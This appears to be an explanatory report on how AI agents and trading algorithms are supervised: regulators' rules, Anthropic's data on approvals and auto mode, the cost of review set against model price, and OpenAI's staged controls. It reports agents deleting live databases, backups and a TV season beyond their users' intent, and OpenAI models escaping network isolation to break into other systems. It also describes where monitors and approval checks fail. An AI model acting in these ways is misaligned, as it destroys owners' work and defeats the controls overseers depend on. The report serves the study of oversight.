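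Regulators also expect some checks regardless of the possible loss. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, expects firms that trade by algorithm to check every order they send to a trading venue, however small. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) sets out this expectation as non-binding guidance. It followed a review prompted by a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022, apparently the one that coincided with Citigroup's sale.

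ESMA also says traders shouldn't be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the limits have first been thoroughly reviewed. To keep traders from dismissing soft blocks too easily, it recommends making them do something active, such as entering the order details again. Clicking "OK" didn't expose the mistake at Citigroup, but retyping the quantity might have.

Having a person approve each order doesn't exempt a firm from these rules. If a computer chose the price, timing or quantity, ESMA still counts the trade as algorithmic and expects the automatic checks.

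### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten firms it examined had adequate checks before each trade. The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms hadn't clearly established who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well. Some firms tested their algorithms under too narrow a range of market conditions, and those that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations.

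The firms the FCA reviewed introduced algorithms cautiously, and some began with small pilot trades that they examined closely. When firms moved an algorithm to a new market, they reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one, even if it had worked elsewhere for years. The same caution would make sense for an AI agent moving from a test database to a live one. The FCA chose only ten firms, so its findings may not hold for the whole industry.

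Regulators have only begun to address AI agents that trade. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its annual report of 9 December 2025, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) by the law firm Debevoise. FINRA warned about agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended.

*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by FINRA executive Greg Ruppert, lists the kinds of agents that brokers are starting to explore. They include agents that analyse markets, devise strategies and carry out trades, with varying amounts of human oversight. FINRA has not written new rules for these agents, and its existing rules still apply.

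The EU's AI Act doesn't currently list AI trading as a high-risk use, so its human-oversight requirements don't cover it, but RTS 6 applies whether or not a trading algorithm uses AI. ESMA warns that many small adjustments to an AI system could add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Firms stay responsible for algorithms they buy, so a bank couldn't pass its legal duties to the supplier of its AI agent.

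### Coding agents with access to live data

A coding agent can do as much damage as its permissions allow. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) appears to describe the same case, and identifies the company as PocketOS and the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus.

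According to Smith, the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database, then deleted the database and its backups. Nobody could realistically have stepped in during those nine seconds. To prevent the loss, someone would have had to block the deletion, remove the key or narrow its permissions beforehand. Backups offer little protection if the agent can delete them as well.

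In another case, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The title of Antipov's (2026) report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), quotes the model's message to the developer. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov describes the case as a lesson for the developer in the dangers of unrestricted permissions.

An approval prompt might not have prevented that mistake. Deleting a test database can be sensible, so a person who saw only the command could have approved it. The prompt would have had to show clearly which database the agent was about to delete. Credentials that worked only on the test database would have been a more reliable safeguard.

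An agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the agent as unsupervised, with access to the production server, and puts the loss at months of work. Almost all of the damage was mission loss.

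| Case | What the agent could reach | Human approval | What the owner lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The live database, through a key in the code | Not established | The database and its backups |
| Claude Opus 5 | A live database, with unrestricted permissions | Not established | Part of the data, after recovery from backups |
| Swedish TV show | The production server | Reportedly unsupervised | A finished season |

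These press and blog accounts are much weaker evidence than the regulators' findings on Knight and Citigroup. Regulators can demand a firm's records and question its staff, while a journalist may have only the owner's version of events. An owner who left a powerful key in the code has a reason to emphasise the agent's mistake over their own, and the company that sold the agent has the opposite incentive.

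Speed is a problem for supervisors of software agents, as it was at Knight. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the numbers are right, the agent deleted about 466 files a second. At that rate, a supervisor who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,000 files.

Brokers must put automatic limits between their trading programs and the market. A start-up that connects a coding agent to its own database usually faces no comparable rule, so the limits depend on what its developers think of in advance.

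### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest person takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. She compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

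Regulators didn't treat the Knight technician or the Citigroup trader this way. Both had made mistakes, but the SEC, the FCA and the PRA penalised the firms and focused on missing checks and limits. The trader had considerable control over the original order but much less over the design of a pop-up with 711 warnings. Either firm could still have disciplined or dismissed its employee, and the fines don't show whether it did.

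When a coding agent causes an accident, some of the blame can fall on the software. A model can write "I am to blame", but it can't pay compensation or lose its job. Headlines about a rogue agent may also distract from the people who gave it access and the company that sold it. This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, where a human operator takes the blame for a system's failure.

The developer in such a case may still have to bear the loss, but whether it is fair to blame them depends on when they had control. A developer who gives an agent unrestricted permissions has a lot of control before it starts and almost none during a nine-second deletion, so it is reasonable to blame them for the permissions but not for failing to react in time. Elish's description would fit much better if an employer had chosen the permissions and then blamed an employee for missing one bad request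 among hundreds.

Naming a responsible person helps only if they have the power and information to act. Under RTS 6, designated staff can authorise an algorithm or turn a disabled one back on, so their responsibility comes with some control. By contrast, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 that didn't state that the firm's controls complied with the rule, because of a drafting error. He didn't notice the error, and eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar mistake. Five months before the accident, Knight had several nominally accountable people, but none of them had found the gaps in its controls.

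### The harmless runs nobody reports

The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker's involvement. This shows that such accidents happen, but their rate depends on the total number of runs. It would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million runs and one in 5.3 million if there were a billion. There could also be many more accidents than these 188, because a company that restores its data quickly has little reason to tell anyone. Cyera sells protection against these risks, so it has a reason to look for cases, but that doesn't make them untrue.

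Accident reports also overrepresent large losses. Journalists are more likely to write about an agent that deletes a television season than about one that deletes a temporary file, so their reports make the typical mistake look more damaging than it is.

Hindsight can make poor supervision look more unusual than it was. Knight's 97 unread emails seem like an obvious warning now, but many firms probably have unread error messages on days when nothing goes wrong. Investigators rarely examine those days. To find out whether ignoring such messages is dangerous, they would need to know how often staff ignored them without harm.

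The reports also can't show that light supervision causes more accidents. Citigroup had warnings, blocks and two monitoring teams, and still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. A fair comparison would need counts of harmless and harmful runs for closely supervised and unsupervised agents that do similar work with similar permissions.

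## How much supervision AI agents get, and what their price changes

Accident reports leave out harmless runs, but companies that sell AI agents have records of them. Anthropic published two large sets of figures in 2026. The first, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, came out in February. It covers 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from agents that customers had built on Claude. It also covers whole sessions of Claude Code.

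### How often people take part

A person appeared to have some part in 73% of the tool calls. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, like sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

If the 0.8% figure is right, someone who approved only irreversible actions would have to read eight requests in every thousand. But those actions are hard to recognise in advance. An agent that has mistaken a live database for a test one, as in one of the reported deletions, has no reason to flag the command deleting it.

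People took part in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If operators supervised according to price, they would be more involved in the complex tasks, because a compiler takes far more of the model's time and would cost more to redo after a crash. Anthropic suggests that people are less involved in these tasks because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

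The Claude Code sessions support the point about experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more. Users with about 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) In Anthropic's interpretation, new users approve each action and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

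That seems plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The most experienced users are also unusual. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who use the agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

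Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Only 11% of these stops were to get approval before acting. The largest group, 35%, were to offer the user a choice between approaches.

These figures describe late 2025 and early 2026, and people have used coding agents much more since then, so the percentages for today's users could be quite different. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 reports that the share of projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

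### A model as the judge

For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the customers' tool calls, so Claude read each call with the surrounding text, decided whether a person was involved, and scored the action's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

Where the researchers could check the results, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. This can happen when a transcript contains a message from a human that the agent is only moderating. The 73% therefore probably overstates the involvement visible in the text. However, some customers may review the work later, where Claude couldn't see it, which would make the true figure higher. If Claude made more mistakes on simple tasks than on complex ones, the rating could also explain part of the gap between 87% and 67%.

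A deeper problem is that the risk scores may not reflect how much harm an action could do. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, while agents retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. How much a trading error could cost depends on how much money is in the account, which the text may not mention, and Claude couldn't always tell whether the trades were real. The group of actions rated riskiest involved disguised code for stealing access keys, but Anthropic believes that many actions of this kind were security tests.

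A model that rates agents' actions may also repeat the agents' mistakes if both are built on the same family of models. If an agent deletes a live database because the surrounding text makes it look like a test copy, a rater that reads the same text may well score the deletion as harmless and reversible. The most dangerous actions could therefore be the most likely to get a low risk score.

Few groups of actions scored high on both risk and autonomy. Operators may be keeping dangerous agents under closer control, but the vast majority of actions were low-risk, so few groups would score high on both even if operators ignored risk. The study also didn't compare cheap models with expensive ones, so it doesn't directly test whether price affects supervision.

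### Approving 97% of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

People may be reading the requests even if they approve 97% of them. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean the user found it unsafe, since they may just prefer to build the thing another way. Still, a user can judge a plan more easily than an isolated command in the middle of a job, because the plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes what the agent is trying to do.

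Anthropic directly tested attention to approval prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research company. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The experimenters then gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated check.

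The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check blocked 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the check, when they should have caught about 16 if people and software made unrelated mistakes. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise, another case of correlated errors.

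For the hypothetical agent with an expected loss of $100 per task, human review at the testers' catch rate saves about $14 per task. If the automated check runs first, the same review saves 57 cents, which pays for about 20 seconds of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour.

The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The check's performance didn't change with session length.

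### Limits of the trial

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells the agent, and customers who aren't interrupted can leave it running for longer. It also reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more finished code changes. The research company recorded the testers' decisions, but Anthropic chose what to test and published the outcome.

The testers had no code of their own at stake. In the virtual heights experiment, people checked more carefully when a mistake seemed more dangerous, so a developer might read a command more closely if it could destroy a year of their work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than most developers are in ordinary work. The trial is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands after many harmless ones, but weaker evidence that the rate in real work is 13.6%.

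Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The comparison is limited because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model did the grading. The figures also don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary sessions, since they cover only flagged ones.

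The automated check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that engineers examined, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. People had caught all 52 actions, either by refusing them at the time or by flagging them later, so human review can find errors that the software misses. Independent testing found more misses, which led Anthropic to strengthen the check.

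Both articles keep a place for human review. The August article recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on). The earlier one warns that switching to the check may be a step backwards for anyone who already reads every request carefully.

Many users weren't reading every request anyway. By June 2026, 62% had at some point either turned off the approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. The check added a safeguard for these users, who had very little protection before.

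On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans, and in October the company said it would extend this to most Claude apps. Many people will therefore stop seeing a prompt for each action unless they ask for one. Anthropic justified the change by pointing to how badly people performed as reviewers, and didn't cite the price of running the agent.

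### What a minute of attention costs

Price does matter to anyone deciding whether to pay for human review as well. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures a model's average cost per task in its benchmark, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, dividing the total cost of running the tests by the number of tasks, and its *Comparison of Models* now gives a weighted average.

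Two models from Meta differ in price by a factor of about 50. Muse Ember costs 14 cents per task and Muse Wonder costs $6.95, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The table compares them with a reviewer who costs $100 an hour, the rate assumed in the earlier examples.

| | Muse Ember | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the Intelligence Index | 36 | 44 |
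| Cost per task | $0.14 | $6.95 |
| Review time that costs as much as the task | 5 seconds | 4 minutes 10 seconds |
| Cost of the task plus one minute of review | $1.81 | $8.62 |
| Review as a share of that cost | 92% | 19% |

If a user spends five seconds reading an approval prompt, their time costs as much as the whole Muse Ember task. At that rate, adding a minute of review to every task takes Muse Ember from 50 times cheaper than Muse Wonder to less than five times cheaper, and nearly all of a company's bill for using Muse Ember is for people. Even at $30 an hour, a minute of review costs 50 cents, more than three times the price of the task.

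That creates pressure to cut the review, but whether the review is worth its cost still depends on the damage it prevents. Suppose both models work on a database where a harmful error would cost $10,000, and the expensive model makes such an error in one task out of 1,000 and the cheap one in two. If a minute of review catches 13.6% of the errors, it saves $1.36 per task with the expensive model and $2.72 with the cheap one. If that minute costs $1.67, only the cheap model's work is worth reviewing.

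The error rates in that example are invented, and a cheaper model doesn't necessarily do more harm. Muse Ember and Muse Wonder both scored 68.1% on one set of automation tests. Muse Ember also declined to answer 64% of the questions on a knowledge test, which reduced its false answers. An operator would need to measure harmful errors in the actual job, because a general score of 36 or 44 doesn't measure them.

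A lower price also changes how much work people hand over. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes Muse Ember as suited to "the work agents repeat all day", such as extracting information and reading long documents. A budget of $1,000 pays for about 144 Muse Wonder tasks or 7,140 Muse Ember tasks. At $100 an hour, spending one minute reviewing each task would take 2.4 hours and cost $240 for Muse Wonder. For Muse Ember it would take 119 hours and cost $11,900, almost 12 times the budget for the agents.

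Expected damage also grows with the number of tasks. If each task carries the same small risk, 7,140 tasks do about 50 times as much harm on average as 144. The owner of many cheap agents may therefore need more oversight in total but be less able to afford human review of each task.

### From approving actions to reading results

Approval prompts work tolerably well with one agent because the user is usually waiting for that agent anyway. In the February study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. If someone ran ten agents with turns of that length, one would stop every 4.5 seconds on average, and several more would be idle by the time the user had read one request.

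Agents are easier to run at the same time when their turns are very long. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Ten agents that each worked for 45 minutes would need attention every four and a half minutes, which leaves time to look at what each has done. Anyone who wants to run many agents at once therefore has a reason to let each work longer before it stops.

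An agent that doesn't stop to ask needs limits set in advance. The user can restrict what it can access, approve a plan, and then read the finished work. Companies that Anthropic describes already work like this. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has research agents that run overnight and leave code changes for engineers to review in the morning. Adobe's agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers receive the finished changes. Anthropic chose these examples, so they are presumably among the more successful ones.

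Checking an agent's results works particularly well for software, because a reviewer can run a program, test it and compare it with the previous version before anyone uses it. Nearly half of the tool calls in the February study were for software engineering. In law or medicine, checking an agent's conclusion may take as much expertise as reaching it. Results also don't always show what the agent did along the way. An agent working overnight could produce excellent code after copying confidential data to a public website, and a reviewer who read only the code wouldn't find out about the leak.

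Software can return decisions to a person when something seems wrong. If auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user therefore reads requests only from the few sessions with repeated problems. If the agent is running without an interface where the user can respond, the process ends instead.

Anthropic argues in the February study that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from this position, but the later trial supports it for routine prompts. The position leaves open who would check that the person nominally in charge can intervene and does so.

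### Whether cheap agents will get less supervision

Labour costs are the strongest reason to expect less human supervision of agents. Muse Ember already matches the best score of Claude Haiku 5.5, another small model, at about a third of the cost per task. If agents' prices keep falling and reviewers' wages don't, managers will probably try to save money on review.

Running many agents also encourages operators to give each one more autonomy, as it does with Starlink's satellites. Low prices make it possible for an ordinary company to run 1,000 agents.

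An agent that is easy to restart may still need supervision, because restarting it doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose an agent reads invoices and enters the amounts in a spreadsheet. If it crashes halfway, its owner can run it again for 14 cents, so nobody needs to watch it. But if the agent can also pay the invoices, a second run may pay some suppliers twice.

A cheap agent also needs the same access as an expensive one to do the same job. One action that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic would have ended processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and deleted training jobs on hundreds of processors. A model at a fiftieth of the price could have done as much damage with the same permissions.

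Liability doesn't fall with the price either. A company whose agent deletes a customer's records owes the customer the same amount whether the run cost 14 cents or $6.95, although a firm with few assets may never pay it. Once the human-oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU AI Act apply, they will depend on what the system is used for rather than its price.

Cheaper models also make automated checks cheaper. Muse Ember charges 10 cents per million input tokens, so a check could read 20,000 tokens for a fifth of a cent. A reviewer paid $100 an hour earns that in about 0.07 seconds. A hundred such checks would cost 20 cents, which is more than an average Muse Ember task. Designers can cut the cost by not checking harmless steps. Auto mode doesn't examine file reads or edits inside the user's own project. It runs a quick yes-or-no filter on everything else, and reasons further only about actions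 that look suspicious. Since August, Anthropic has not charged most of its individual and team subscribers for the check.

A cheap check could also fail more often than the one in Anthropic's trial, which would have run on a different model. Running the same agent three times for 42 cents and comparing the answers doesn't solve the problem either, because copies often make the same mistake.

Cheap agents will very probably get less human attention per action, and the change in Claude Code's defaults shows that this is already happening. Total oversight need not fall, because owners can spend part of the savings on narrower permissions, automated checks and human review of the few irreversible actions. Owners are most likely to do this if they would have to pay for the damage.

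### OpenAI's strongest models

The models that AI companies are still developing are at the other end of the price range. They are expensive to train, few people have access to them, and their developers control them far more tightly than most customers control an agent. Price appears to determine oversight here, so the developers' reasons for this control matter.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out how the company controls its most advanced models. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages:

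| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems for training and testing | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff's everyday work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's own training to behave as intended, automated filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' own tasks and systems | The same training and filters, plus investigation afterwards |

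OpenAI gives three reasons for the strict controls during research, and the cost of the model isn't one of them. First, the models haven't yet had all the safety training and reviews they need for release. Second, researchers sometimes have many more agents working together than customers do, such as 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Third, training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

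The third reason also explains why a person couldn't approve each action. If every one of those 10,000 agents asked a question once an hour, nearly three requests would arrive every second. OpenAI relies instead on limits and automated monitoring. It trains the models without an internet connection, as Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Software monitors everything the frontier models produce and stops a job if a model reaches the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and that also halts the output if the system itself fails.

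These arrangements followed failures. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the job for another two and a half hours.

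Price doesn't easily explain the July case. The model that did most of it was an unreleased research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to customers. Size is only a rough guide to cost, but the unreleased model doesn't seem to have been much more or less expensive. It had not been prepared for release, and its task involved breaking into things.

Other OpenAI documents also point to capability. *Path to Astra* explains that the company's Astra model needs stronger safeguards because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of the same hacking ability. OpenAI also wants more design assurance, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers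 to produce structured safety documents before they continue certain kinds of frontier training.

Companies don't always give their real reasons for restricting a model, and danger sounds better in public than expense. OpenAI's actions are better evidence of its motives. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it investigated the leak. A company mainly concerned with recovering its investment would have had good reason to keep going. The controls also change as a model moves from research to internal use to release, even though the model and its development cost stay the same.

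Accountability could also explain much of this. The July incident damaged another company's systems, and OpenAI had to explain it publicly. OpenAI then tightened its rules, and the embarrassment may have mattered as much as the models' abilities. The two are hard to separate here because a more capable model may give its developer more to answer for.

OpenAI does protect the commercial value of its models in one way: after release, it looks for customers who are using a model's answers to train a copy of it, a practice called distillation. This guards against users copying the model's abilities, which they could do through thousands of harmless requests. The isolation and the 35-second stop instead protect other people's systems from the model.

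A cheap model that could hack as well as Astra would help distinguish the effect of price on safeguards from the effect of capability. OpenAI's stated reasoning implies that such a model should get the same safeguards as Astra, even at 14 cents a task.
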